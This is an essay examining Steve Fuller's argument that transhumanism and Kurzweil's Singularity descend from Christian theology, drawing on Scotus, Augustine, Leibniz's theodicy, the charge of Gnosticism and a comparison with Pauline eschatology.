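# Steve Fuller on the Singularity and Transhumanism as Secular Eschatology

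## Background: Fuller, the Singularity and eschatology

Steve Fuller (born 1959) is an American philosopher and sociologist of science at the University of Warwick in England. He argues that modern science and the movement to remake human beings through technology continue the project, begun in Christian theology, of recovering a likeness to God. He interprets the Singularity in the same way. This is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast and deep to foresee. Its best-known forecaster, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it around 2045. Several scholars of religion have compared his forecast to an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history and the final fate of persons and the world.

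### Fuller's work

Fuller took a master's degree at Cambridge and a doctorate at Pittsburgh, both in history and philosophy of science, according to the London Interdisciplinary School's profile *Steve Fuller*. In 1987 he founded the journal *Social Epistemology*, and a year later he published a book of the same name. His chair at Warwick is named after Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who founded a religion without God.

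Epistemology is the theory of knowledge. Fuller (2015), in *Knowledge*, defines social epistemology as "the normative study of knowledge as a product of social organization". "Normative" means that he asks how people ought to organise inquiry, as well as how they do. His founding question, from 1988, is how people should organise the pursuit of knowledge when many pursue it at once, each with roughly the same imperfect mental capacities and with uneven access to what the others are doing. He treats this partly as an economic problem. Any goal of inquiry has costs that somebody has to bear, and the social epistemologist asks whether the goal is worth them.

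Fuller takes two assumptions from the economist Adam Smith: that people will change even their fundamental habits if they have sufficient reason, and that freer conditions release untapped potential. He concludes that human history has revealed only a fraction of what people can do. A thinker who believes this about institutions may well come to believe it about biology, and from there to support remaking the human body. Malapi-Nelson (2018) instead points to a motive. He argues that a single worry about what disruptive technologies will do to humanity lies behind Fuller's most controversial positions, including his support for transhumanism and for a form of intelligent design (the view that a designing mind best explains some features of living things). Fuller himself connects these two positions, describing his own defence of design in biology as the prehistory of transhumanism.

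Fuller developed the argument in three books, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) lists as a trilogy: *Humanity 2.0* (2011), *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) and *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the last written with Veronika Lipinska. "Humanity 2.0" is Fuller's name for a future humanity no longer tied to its present biological form. The proactionary principle is the rule that people should prefer taking risks, and learning from failure, to avoiding possible harm. Theology was already part of the first book. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (2012) noted its argument that human and divine minds overlap in intelligence and creativity.

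*Knowledge* followed in 2015. Warwick called the book the most sustained extension of Fuller's career-long project in its entry for Britain's national research assessment (*Knowledge*, REF 2021). Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, finds in it an unorthodox theology that ends in a call for maximal human experimentation. The book has little on the Singularity, though. Its index lists about two dozen pages for theodicy, the attempt to reconcile evil and suffering with a good God or a just final order, and nine for transhumanism, but has no entry for Kurzweil, the Singularity or eschatology. Fuller applies the book's premises to the Singularity elsewhere, most directly in written answers to a philosophy class at the University of North Texas, published as *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, 2014).

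*Nietzschean Meditations* (2019) returned to the transhuman future, and around that book interviewers began to use openly religious labels. A notice carried by the Lifeboat Foundation lists "Transhumanism as a materialist theology" among the topics of a long conversation with Fuller, and the FUTURES Podcast advertises *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* as including his thoughts on transhumanism as "a science based religion". These are the hosts' summaries and may not be his wording. "Secular eschatology" may not be his phrase either, since it does not appear in his answers to the Texas students, where he writes about recovering divinity rather than about last things.

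### Kurzweil's forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil traces the idea of the Singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was writing about a "technological singularity" by 1983.

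In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". His sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), includes the merging of humans with machines in the definition. He predicts that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. While Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, Kurzweil expects humans to join them, and he holds that the resulting civilisation will still be human even when most of its thinking is not biological.

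The forecast is based on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which increases the rate of growth itself. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation.

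Kurzweil generalises from computing to technology as a whole, and claims that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. His best-known figures can be reproduced by measuring each century in years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512), or about 20 years, and the twenty-first comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years. The thousandfold difference follows entirely from the assumed doubling. Kurzweil has a measured series for the price of computing, but his evidence for technical change in general is lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and the shrinking gaps between them. He combines fifteen such lists to show that the curve does not depend on his own choices. That strengthens his case, but all fifteen lists are modern, and their compilers may well have recorded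 recent events in finer detail than remote ones, which would by itself make the gaps appear to shrink.

| When | What Kurzweil expects |
|---|---|
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test: in conversation by text, judges cannot tell it from a human |
| 2030s | People connect the upper layers of the neocortex to the cloud |
| 2045 | The Singularity: human minds have grown many millions-fold |
| End of the century | Nonbiological intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence |
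| No date | Intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the matter and energy of the universe |

The last row comes from Kurzweil's history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. The first is physics and chemistry, followed by life and DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth epoch technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil thinks the time this takes depends on whether the speed of light limit can be overcome, but he has no doubt that it will happen, and calls it "the destiny of the universe".

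Kurzweil is more guarded about whether the outcome will be good. In his 2005 book, he calls the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian and warns that it will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. In the sequel, he writes that humanity's survival is in question if it fails to meet the challenges along the way.

Fuller expects people to converge with computers, but probably later than Kurzweil thinks. In the dialogue with students published by Brown and colleagues, he argues that Moore's law describes only how fast computing capacity grows, not how fast a society absorbs it. This objection is fair to Moore's law but only partly fair to Kurzweil, who treats that law as one case of a wider one and includes adoption in his evidence, noting that the web went from inception to mass use within a decade. Fuller describes the Singularity as a merging of minds and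 rejects the idea that one mind would dominate the rest, which puts him closer to Kurzweil than to Good.

### Transhuman and posthuman

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to extend their lives and powers far beyond present biological limits. It is a recommendation, whereas the Singularity is a prediction, so a person could accept one without the other. Someone may expect the Singularity and dread it, or want a longer life and a sharper mind without expecting any sudden break in history.

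Fuller treats the posthuman as the opposite of the transhuman. The transhuman path amplifies the powers that set humans apart. Humans could become posthuman, he told the class, "simply by reintegrating with nature" and letting their distinctive features shrink, in what he called a radical Green paradise. In a summary of his position published by LSE (2013), Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, represents the view that humans are closer to animals, and Kurzweil, with his "spiritual machines", represents the view that they are closer to God.

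Other writers distinguish transhumanism from posthumanism differently, which causes confusion. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, introduces Kurzweil as a key posthumanist author, because in that usage the posthuman is whatever succeeds biological humanity. In Fuller's usage, Kurzweil is at the far transhuman end. Fuller also does not think the word "human" must apply to only one species. He expects it to survive as a standard that some animals and machines will meet.

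Fuller supports transhumanism, but not uncritically. In the same dialogue, he describes its ethic as one in which everyone counts as "always already disabled", since any natural ability falls short of what enhancement could provide. He names two serious problems with this. A person's sense of superiority fades as others acquire the same advantage, and nobody has a reasonable way to opt out when the standard of "normal" keeps rising. He does not consider either problem a reason to stop pursuing enhancement, because he thinks dissatisfaction is the natural human condition.

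### Eschatology, and three claims about the Singularity

Chapter 15 of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians contains a compact Christian eschatology that covers both parts of the definition, what becomes of persons and what becomes of the world. Paul teaches that the dead will rise with imperishable bodies and that the living will change "in the twinkling of an eye". He also teaches that Christ will destroy death, the last enemy, and then hand the kingdom to the Father, and God will become "all in all".

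Millenarianism is narrower than eschatology. It is the expectation of a coming, collective and total transformation of life on Earth, and is named after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. A believer who hopes for heaven after death but expects history to go on much as before has an eschatology but is not a millenarian. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 fits the definition of millenarianism fairly well, and his sixth epoch is eschatological in the full sense because it describes the future of the whole cosmos.

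The implications of the fit between the Singularity and eschatology depend on which of three claims a writer is making. A claim of *resemblance* is that the Singularity looks like an eschatology. A claim of *descent* is that it comes from one, through some chain of people and texts. A claim of *function* is that it does for its believers what an eschatology does for religious believers. None of these claims implies either of the others. For example, a football club may do for its supporters much of what a parish once did, even if the club did not grow out of a parish.

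Resemblance is the easiest claim to check because it requires only the texts. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with popular Christian writing about the end times and finds that both predict distinct stages in the future of the cosmos, though he also calls the two outlooks profoundly different in important ways. Michael DeLashmutt goes further. He reads Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler as describing how technology will usher in "an eschatological kingdom" where human and cosmic finitude end. Kurzweil and the apostle Paul both expect the body to be transformed and death to be defeated. But Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever, and his break in history is only apparent, since it is a steep stretch of a continuous curve. In his account, no one judges the dead, and the outcome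 could still be a catastrophe.

Showing that Singularity thinking descends from Christianity requires evidence that the ideas were passed on. *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, argues that technological posthumanists draw "wittingly or unwittingly" on theosis, the Christian teaching that humans can become godlike, and traces the idea from Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. Including unwitting influence makes the claim hard to refute, because a thinker's silence about Christianity no longer counts against it. The evidence of influence varies considerably between thinkers. Tipler is a committed Christian who, as Fuller notes, supports the Singularity on theological as well as scientific grounds. Kurzweil recalls being educated in a Unitarian church that spent six months on one religion and then moved to the next, under the motto "many paths to the truth".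 He could have absorbed Christian hopes there, but he was taught several other traditions too.

Whether the Singularity functions as a religious idea depends on what people do with it. Robert Geraci points to apocalyptic themes in fiction, professional writing and government documents about robotics and AI, and to the money and publicity that went to Kurzweil's Singularity University. He concludes that religious discourse has real power in technological progress. His evidence concerns funding and public attention more than whether the Singularity consoles people or shapes how they live. Kurzweil's own vocabulary suggests it may, since he uses "singularitarian" for a person who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Many transhumanists nonetheless deny that their outlook is religious.

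Fuller mainly argues that transhumanism and the idea of the Singularity descend from biblical theology. He holds that humans, whom the Bible describes as made in God's image, have begun to recover their lost divinity through science and technology, and that the Singularity and transhumanism in general are important expressions of the aspiration to regain it. He thinks transhumanists would do better to admit this theology than to deny it.

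## Fuller's premise: humans as gods in the making

On the first page of *Knowledge*, Fuller writes that "humans are gods in the making". Lynch calls the book Fuller's most metaphysical, because it turns this idea into a general theory of knowledge. The idea comes from Genesis 1, where God makes humans in his own image and likeness. Theologians call this doctrine *imago dei* and have long disagreed over whether the likeness lies in human reason or in the task of governing other creatures. Fuller takes the doctrine almost literally. He holds that human and divine minds are of the same kind but differ in how much they know and can do.

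In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, a reply to Lynch's review, Fuller (2016) calls this doctrine an "eschatological vision" and expects it to disturb ordinary churchgoers. He does not add the word "secular". Although the doctrine concerns the creation, it is also eschatological because Fuller thinks humans lost their likeness to God and may regain it, so his account of where they came from implies where they are going.

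### The argument of *Knowledge*

Set out in order, the argument has four steps:

1. God made humans in his image, so human minds resemble the mind that designed nature.
2. Humans can therefore understand nature.
3. Modern science reaches far beyond anything that survival requires, which confirms that humans have minds of this kind.
4. By doing science, and eventually by remaking themselves, humans carry on work that God began.

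The link between the likeness and an intelligible world belongs to natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from nature. In Fuller's version, as Lynch explains it, God communicates with humans through the design of the world, which takes the form of laws and almost of a language. Someone who learns to read it finds out how God created things and can begin to create in the same way. This is why Fuller titles one chapter "Epistemology as Divine Psychology" and remarks that "human artifice is marked by the intelligence of the divine artificer".

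Fuller's premise depends mostly on the argument from the reach of science, because that argument starts from something non-believers also accept. Physicists state laws that hold inside black holes, where nobody will ever make an observation, and their mathematics is far more exact than an animal's habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. Fuller concludes that the power of scientific knowledge is "decidedly non-Darwinian". It takes humans out of their natural habitats and leads them to replace those habitats with others. He adds that naturalists, who hold that nature is all there is, should be able to explain how science itself arose if they are to be consistent. Fuller thinks they cannot do so without appealing to something outside nature.

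Fuller's move from science to self-transformation depends on his view of knowledge. For him, to know something is to be able to make or do something with it, rather than to have a picture that matches a finished reality. Where the evidence leaves several theories open, he thinks people should choose the interpretation that best helps them transform the world. On this view, people have no reason to leave their own bodies unchanged. In *Knowledge*, Humanity 2.0 may abandon much of its carbon-based biology and gain "a less impeded version of our divine qualities".

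A Christian can accept the likeness and still refuse that move. In a published debate with the Italian theologian Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti, Fuller asks the Church to be more open to an "adventurous approach to nature", in keeping with the new genetics. Tanzella-Nitti answers that human progress has to respect the creature's "ontological foundations", meaning what the creature fundamentally is, and that progress which ignores them is an illusion. He treats a creature's limits as part of what God made, including many that Fuller sees as obstacles hiding the likeness.

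### Scotus: the same words for God and for humans

Fuller bases his comparison of human and divine minds on the doctrine of univocal predication, which he takes from John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan philosopher who died in 1308. A word is univocal when it has one meaning wherever it applies. In the dialogue that Brown and colleagues published, Fuller explains that if God is all-good and all-knowing, then "good" and "knowing" mean the same thing for God as for humans, "except we've got less of it".

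By Scotus's test, a concept is univocal if it has enough unity that affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction. The word "bank" fails, because a man can own a bank (a firm) and not own a bank (the side of a river) without contradiction. Scotus thought that "being" and "wise" pass, even when applied to God. One of his arguments is that a person can be certain that God is a being while doubting whether God is finite or infinite. The concept he is certain of can't be either of the two he doubts, so it must be a neutral one that covers both.

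Scotus is usually contrasted with Thomas Aquinas. According to LSE's summary, Fuller holds that Scotus started the "project of humanity" with his theory that words such as "good" have the same meaning when applied to God and to humans, whereas Aquinas had an equivocal theory, on which the meanings would be unrelated. This is unfair to Aquinas, who rejected both pure equivocation and univocity. He held that such words apply to God by analogy, much as "healthy" applies both to a person and to the food that keeps the person well. On this view, human goodness is an effect of God's goodness and resembles it, but is not a smaller portion of it.

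*God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* reports that Fuller and Lipińska consider Scotus's narrowing of the gap a turning point in modernity. The theologians of Radical Orthodoxy, a movement associated with John Milbank and Catherine Pickstock, also trace modernity to Scotus but deplore the result. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes Scotus as the villain of their history. Fuller tells much the same story but approves of the result.

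Univocity does not support everything Fuller uses it to support. Scotus offered it as a theory of concepts, to show how people can reason about God without their words changing meaning partway through the argument, and he denied that God and creatures have any reality in common. He also held that God's perfections are infinite. Finite steps never reach an infinite amount. Even a mind that doubled its knowledge every year would still have a finite amount after any number of years. Fuller can therefore cite Scotus for the claim that humans know things in the same sense that God does, but not for the claim that humans once had more of the divine perfections or can regain them. He turns to Augustine for that.

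### Augustine: were humans ever gods?

Augustine, a North African bishop of the fourth and fifth centuries, made original sin a central Christian doctrine. In the 2020 FUTURES Podcast conversation, Fuller credits him with the view that humans are "failed Gods" rather than superior animals. On this reading, humans began as gods, and the expulsion from Eden in a way turned them into animals. They still have the ambitions of their former state and are "bumbling around trying to realise" them. Fuller thinks this describes a scientific civilisation better than Darwin does, though he allows that humans may bumble into extinction.

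Augustine's *City of God* supports part of this. In book 12 he writes that if the first humans had obeyed, they would have joined the company of the angels without dying, and that disobedience condemned them to live like beasts, as slaves of appetite. In book 14 he even speaks of created gods, but he adds at once that they are gods only by sharing in the true God. He places human nature between the angels and the beasts from the start, and he gives Adam an animal body that needed food before the first sin. Augustine's first humans lost the prospect of a higher life, but they had never been gods by nature.

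Augustine's account of the sin is a bigger difficulty for Fuller, who takes the idea of a lost inheritance from Augustine but leaves out his reason for the loss. Augustine blames pride. The first couple wanted to be self-sufficient, and "by craving to be more, man becomes less". He also says that human nature could fall away from God only because God had made it out of nothing, so the fall reveals the distance between creature and creator that Fuller wants to reduce. On this account, trying to recover divinity by human ingenuity looks more like repeating the offence than curing it.

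Fuller borrows from Augustine more safely in his reply to Lynch. There he contrasts what he calls a strategic attitude to error, in which error is an adversary that keeps returning in new and more insidious forms, with what he calls a parametric one, in which error is a passive gap that one can fill. Augustine's theory that evil is an absence of good belongs with the parametric attitude, and Fuller describes original sin as "our own freely lost divinity", which humans might somehow redeem. He suggests that a shift towards this attitude encouraged Francis Bacon and other early experimenters to think that nature's secrets might be easier to extract than those of people, who try to evade questioning. This claim about what gave scientists confidence could be true even if humans were never divine.

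### Does science need a theology?

Lynch's main objection to the argument from the reach of science is that evolved capacities have by-products. Reading, for example, relies on powers of sight and speech that evolved for other purposes, because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced an organ for it. Lynch thinks that science and religion also rely on older capacities. Once those capacities exist, human institutions can evolve culturally, at a level of selection separate from the genetic one. Science is a peculiar result of that process, and it does not have to help any individual scientist survive.

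Lynch also rejects an assumption that Fuller attributes to Darwinists, that a belief must be true if it helps an animal survive. Citing the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he points out that an animal is better off wrongly suspecting a predator in the bushes than failing to notice a real one. But if evolved minds make useful mistakes, the success of science needs more explaining, which is Fuller's complaint. Lynch's position works only if scientific institutions correct the errors of the people in them. They do so some of the time, through instruments, replication and argument between rivals.

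In *Humanity 2.0*, Fuller says that actively promoting a broadly Abrahamic theology is necessary to motivate students to take up science. *Book Review*, an online notice of that book, replies that many scientists are convinced Darwinists and do cosmology and particle physics anyway, perhaps through an "evolutionary misfire" of a curiosity that once had practical uses. Fuller's claim is therefore false of individual scientists. His historical case is stronger, since he can say that unbelieving physicists inherited an ambition that believers such as Newton created. He correctly argues that even if naturalists eventually absorb every insight that religion inspired, this would not show that the religion was unnecessary, though a belief that was necessary in Newton's time may no longer be.

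By 2020 Fuller was challenging evolutionary psychologists to explain why an animal would pursue science and technology that expose it to ever greater risks. On his account of Darwin, an animal tries to stay in balance with its environment and to reproduce without exhausting it. But natural selection favours whichever organisms leave more surviving offspring, and does not reward that kind of restraint. Darwin took the picture of populations pressing against their food supply from the economist Thomas Malthus, as Fuller himself describes in his reply to Lynch, so a species that overruns its resources is behaving as Darwin would expect.

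The by-product account does not explain why the universe is regular enough for brief mathematical laws to describe it. A designer would explain that, but the regularity alone does not show that the designer resembles human beings or that they share its powers, both of which Fuller's argument requires.

On the same first page where he calls humans gods in the making, Fuller also concedes that God's existence may be only a useful assumption, one that motivates people to transform the world as if it had been created for their use. This concession makes his position easier to hold but his argument much weaker. If God is only a useful assumption, theology may explain why people put effort into science, but not why science succeeds.

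Fuller was once closer to Lynch's view. His second book, published in 1989, endorsed evolutionary biology as the basis for a naturalistic science of science. *After the Gold Rush*, a later critique of what its title calls his theosis, proposes to return to that early work and add recent research on how humans evolved biologically and culturally.

### Theodicy and the price of progress

If humans are completing a divine task, the disasters along the way need explaining. Fuller turns to theodicy, taking the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz as his model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* explains that Leibniz, in his mature work, treated evil as a local imperfection within some larger good. In this view, God wills the good and merely permits the imperfection. Fuller infers that what looks like evil on God's part is really human ignorance of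 the whole, so "evil becomes error", and people can learn from errors.

*Knowledge* applies this to history. Fuller considers theodicy the best model for treating every mistake, and even every evil, as a lesson on the way to "a just world order". At the end of the process, "total knowledge will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it", which makes his theory of knowledge an eschatology.

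The proactionary principle applies the same reasoning to decisions with unknown outcomes. Fuller generalises it from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances when people make bold conjectures and find out where they fail. Under a precautionary rule, people hold back from a new drug or technology that might cause serious harm. Fuller objects that such a rule wrongly implies "inherent limits to our capacity for action", and that science would not have progressed without a willingness to explore risky ideas. In his reply to Lynch, he calls human progress itself a "bold hypothesis". He argues that the longer humanity beats the odds, the more likely it is that humans know what they are doing, even if they suffer several significant setbacks.

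The inference from survival to understanding is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a species which understands its situation survives every gamble, while a lucky one has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each. Surviving ten gambles then multiplies the odds that the species understands what it is doing by 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9. The lucky species still has a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten, and if it dies out, no one is left to record the evidence that it lacked understanding.

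Lynch objects on moral grounds that this theodicy can excuse any level of suffering. After the Gulag and the Holocaust, he finds it hard to believe that anyone could accept such evils as part of a larger plan. He expects the experiments to benefit a select few, while many others suffer chemical exposure, damaged health or derangement from failed enhancements. Lynch (2021), in *Zombie Epistemology*, finds Fuller's transhumanism interesting because it forces people to consider the long-term trajectory of the species, but he objects to sacrificing actual people to a hypothetical future.

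Two features of Fuller's own theology make the objection stronger. Leibniz was explaining what an all-knowing God may permit, whereas human beings who permit an evil for the sake of a larger good are guessing that the good will follow. Fuller also denies that God is all-powerful, and says that God has to struggle against matter. But if matter can frustrate God's intentions, some suffering may serve no plan, and total knowledge would then reveal it as waste.

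In reply, Fuller grants that the God of theodicy may be rational and efficient "but not very compassionate", and he thinks that Darwin, who had lost a daughter, rejected such a God largely on moral grounds. Fuller then describes a Protestant tradition, going back to Calvin, in which compassion is good only as a means and can do harm if it gives people a false sense of security. He traces this tradition through Malthus to the geneticist Ronald Fisher, a Christian and a eugenicist, who wanted people to consider the laws of heredity when deciding whether to have children. Fuller acknowledges the Nazi atrocities and the crude ideas of disability behind welfare-state eugenics, but he still considers this line of thought "the direction of normative travel" and believes that it leads to a better place.

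The reply explains where theodicy came from and why Fuller admires it, but not how much suffering would be too much. He comes closest to setting a limit in his answers to the Texas students, where he makes autonomy a "bottom-line condition for humanity", meaning that "the people themselves need to say yes". Requiring consent would rule out much of what Lynch fears, including compulsory experiments. It would help less with pollution or a changed climate, which also harm people who never agreed to the risk. In the same answers Fuller says that those who dare win, but that the winners may be other people with whom the daring identify, perhaps in a later generation, a bargain that volunteers can accept only on their own behalf.

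### The charge of Gnosticism

Gnosticism is the modern name for a group of religious teachings from the first centuries of Christianity that the Church condemned as heresy. Gnostics typically believed that a lesser power made the material world badly, that a spark of the divine is trapped in the human body, and that knowledge can free the spark.

Mark Shiffman, a professor of classical studies, accused transhumanism of Gnosticism in "Humanity 4.5", an essay published in the religious magazine *First Things* in November 2015. Mars Hill Audio (2018), which released a reading of the essay, describes his target as an attitude that treats life and consciousness as data and the body as "disposable wetware". Shiffman traces this attitude to the thirteenth century. The American Conservative, which calls Fuller the leading academic promoter of transhumanism, notes that Shiffman supports his case by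 quoting Fuller on the essentially religious reasons for embracing it.

Lynch, a Darwinian, finds the same heresy in the details of *Knowledge*. In Fuller's reading of Genesis, matter exists before God creates anything, and God has to overcome its resistance. Genesis gives this reading some support by opening with a formless earth and dark waters, though the Church came to teach that God created the world out of nothing. Lynch traces Fuller's transhumanism to this theology. If matter obstructs God's intentions, the body obstructs human intentions, and becoming transhuman is the full test of whether people have fulfilled the promise of the divine within them.

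Malapi-Nelson answered Shiffman in 2016 with a short article, "Some Clarifying Points Regarding Shiffman's Criticism of Fuller". Malapi-Nelson (2018), in *On a Study of Steve Fuller*, presents Fuller as a defender of human dignity. He also reports that Fuller recognises Russian cosmism, a heterodox offshoot of Orthodox Christianity, as an important predecessor of transhumanism. Cosmists hoped to travel through space and gather the scattered particles of the dead so that science could resurrect them, which counts against the charge of despising matter. But Malapi-Nelson also praises a sentence from Francis Remedios and Val Dusek's book on Fuller, "humanity would continue if homo sapiens end", which makes the present human body dispensable.

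The accusation of contempt is weaker for matter in general than for the body. Gnostics wanted to leave the material world, whereas Fuller wants to remake it, and a mind running on silicon still depends on matter. But in the 2020 conversation, Fuller says that transhumanists treat the body as a platform for human powers, and he describes the ability to migrate across platforms as part of "our spirituality". Augustine again gives Fuller little support. Augustine had spent years among the Manichaeans, a sect with a similar suspicion of matter, and after leaving them he insisted that the sinful soul had corrupted the flesh, rather than the reverse.

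The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Can Transhumanism Lead Us Back to Orthodoxy?* turns the accusation of Gnosticism against popular Christianity, asking whether transhumanism might be a rejection of the Gnosticism already present there. That defence suits transhumanists who want to repair the biological body and go on living in it, but it suits Fuller less well because he expects humanity to survive the loss of that body.

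## The Singularity's Christian and Comtean ancestry

Fuller's claim that the Singularity expresses a wish for lost divinity began as an answer to a question about the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In the dialogue that Brown and colleagues published, Fuller says that Heidegger defines humans by what they lack compared with God, namely the ability to remain silent and to escape time. Fuller accepts the comparison but thinks humans can overcome these limits. He writes that, through science and technology, they have begun to reopen communication with God, to "break through the barrier of temporality" and to recover their divinity.

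Fuller does not explain what breaking through temporality would involve. An uploaded mind that ran for a million years would still experience one moment after another, whereas the God of classical theology sees every moment at once. Scientific knowledge comes closer to God's view, because a physical law holds at all times. If this is what Fuller means, the Singularity matters more for what the merged minds would know than for how long anyone would live.

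Fuller mentions the physicist Frank Tipler to show that Kurzweil is not alone in predicting a singularity, and says he takes Tipler "quite seriously". But Tipler's singularity is a different event. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argues that the universe will eventually collapse to a point of infinite density, which physicists also call a singularity. He expects that by then life will have spread everywhere, and that its computers will draw enough energy from the collapse to recreate everyone who has ever lived. A critical review on Internet Infidels quotes his promise to bereaved readers: "Be comforted, you and they shall live again." Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which counts against a collapse. Tipler's example shows that a Christian can hope for much of what Kurzweil hopes for, but not that Kurzweil got the hope from Christianity.

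Fuller argues for a later date than Kurzweil's because he expects slow uptake. He grants that an innovation becomes cheaper as it spreads, which helps it spread further, but sees no reason for this to happen at the pace of Moore's law. By late 2026, uptake had lagged much less than his argument suggests. More than a billion people were using AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, and the strongest systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the merging of humans and machines that both men predict had barely started. The date does not settle the theological claim, because a hope can have Christian origins whether it comes true in 2045, a century later or never. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844, and when he did not, some of them went on to found the Adventist churches.

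### Fuller's recent remarks on AI

Fuller's later comments on AI contain little theology. Writing about ChatGPT in 2023, he mentioned the Singularity only as the plot of the film *Transcendence*, in which a scientist resembling Kurzweil uploads his mind and brings down the world's computers. He thought people should give up their bias towards carbon over silicon and improve their own performance. He also hoped that humans and AI systems would find common ground in deciphering alien forms of intelligence.

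In FUTURES Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, recorded in November 2025, Fuller pointed out that AI draws on what humans have written. He estimated that about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less unread or uncited, and said AI could search all of them without sharing scholars' prejudices about what is worth reading. This is optimistic, since a model trained on text tends to reproduce whatever the text repeats most often. A machine that pools the work of millions of writers resembles the merging of minds he described in 2014 more than anything else in these remarks, but he does not make the connection. He does use religious terms for technology in general, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber to compare the originators of a technology to prophets and the people who make its use routine to priests. This comparison describes how religions and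 technologies become established, so it would apply as well to the printing press as to AI.

### "Secular eschatology"

Fuller applies the phrase "secular eschatology" to Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) rather than to the Singularity. In his opening essay for *A debate between Steve Fuller and Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti* (2019), he calls the book "probably the last major work" to present human progress in that way. Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued that liberal democracy was the final form of government. Fuller contrasts him with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose account of a long decline in violence is not eschatological because it describes progress away from something without suggesting an end point.

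Kurzweil's forecast passes this test because it ends with the universe waking up. But Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* thirteen years after Fukuyama's book, so if Fukuyama's was the last major work of its kind, Fuller did not consider Kurzweil's either major or a full eschatology. Commentators have been less hesitant. In *A Rapture of the Nerds*, Paura writes that transhumanism offers its followers "an explicit eschatology" and compares it with the Parousia, the Christian expectation of Christ's return.

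### Kurzweil and Christian eschatology compared

| Element | Christian teaching | Kurzweil | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in history | Christ returns and ends the present age | Around 2045, change becomes too fast and deep to foresee | Partial |
| Transformed bodies | The dead and the living receive imperishable bodies | Technology rebuilds the body or replaces it | Close |
| Victory over death | The dead rise | People who survive until the technology arrives need not die | Partial |
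| Judgement | Christ judges the living and the dead | None | Missing |
| Grace | God gives salvation | Humans engineer it | Missing |

The Christian and transhumanist timetables are more alike than the table suggests. Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelist whose bestsellers matched current events to biblical prophecies. In the 2020 FUTURES Podcast conversation, Fuller said transhumanists present the Singularity as the moment "when heaven happens", and complained that they always set the date just within their own lifespans. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. Fuller calls this narcissism, but Paul had a similar expectation when he told the Corinthians that "we shall not all sleep", meaning that some of them would still be alive at the end.

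Paul and Kurzweil differ more in the bodies they promise. The Kurzweil Library's *God in the Machine* summarises Kurzweil's forecast that minds will be transferred to computers, bodies will be immune to disease and ageing, and technology will make Earth a paradise. Paul's risen dead have a new kind of body, but an uploaded mind may have no body at all. Fuller finds uploading philosophically problematic because people struggle to understand how consciousness could become a stream of information that a machine goes on processing. He compares it with the digital afterlife industry, whose programs generate new text, audio and video in the style of a dead person. Such a program might comfort the bereaved, but it would not fulfil Paul's promise that the dead will live again.

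Kurzweil's forecast includes no judgement on humanity, but a related forecast by the British philosopher Nick Land comes close to one. As Fuller describes him, Land accepts that technology is accelerating but expects it to wreck the planet. He welcomes this because he thinks the survivors will be humbler and will see themselves as one species among others. The destruction would be something like a punishment for human pride, though it would come through historical events rather than from a judge. Kurzweil also warns of catastrophe, but as a danger to avoid rather than a punishment people deserve.

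The most serious difference between transhumanism and Christianity is that transhumanism has no grace, which in Christian teaching is God's unearned help, without which people cannot be saved. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters argues that transhumanists wrongly believe greater intelligence can redeem people, and that only love can transform them. An intelligent person can still be cruel, and more intelligence would make the cruelty more effective. Tanzella-Nitti says in the debate that a wounded humanity can become "trans-human" through Christ, so progress does not depend only on what people build.

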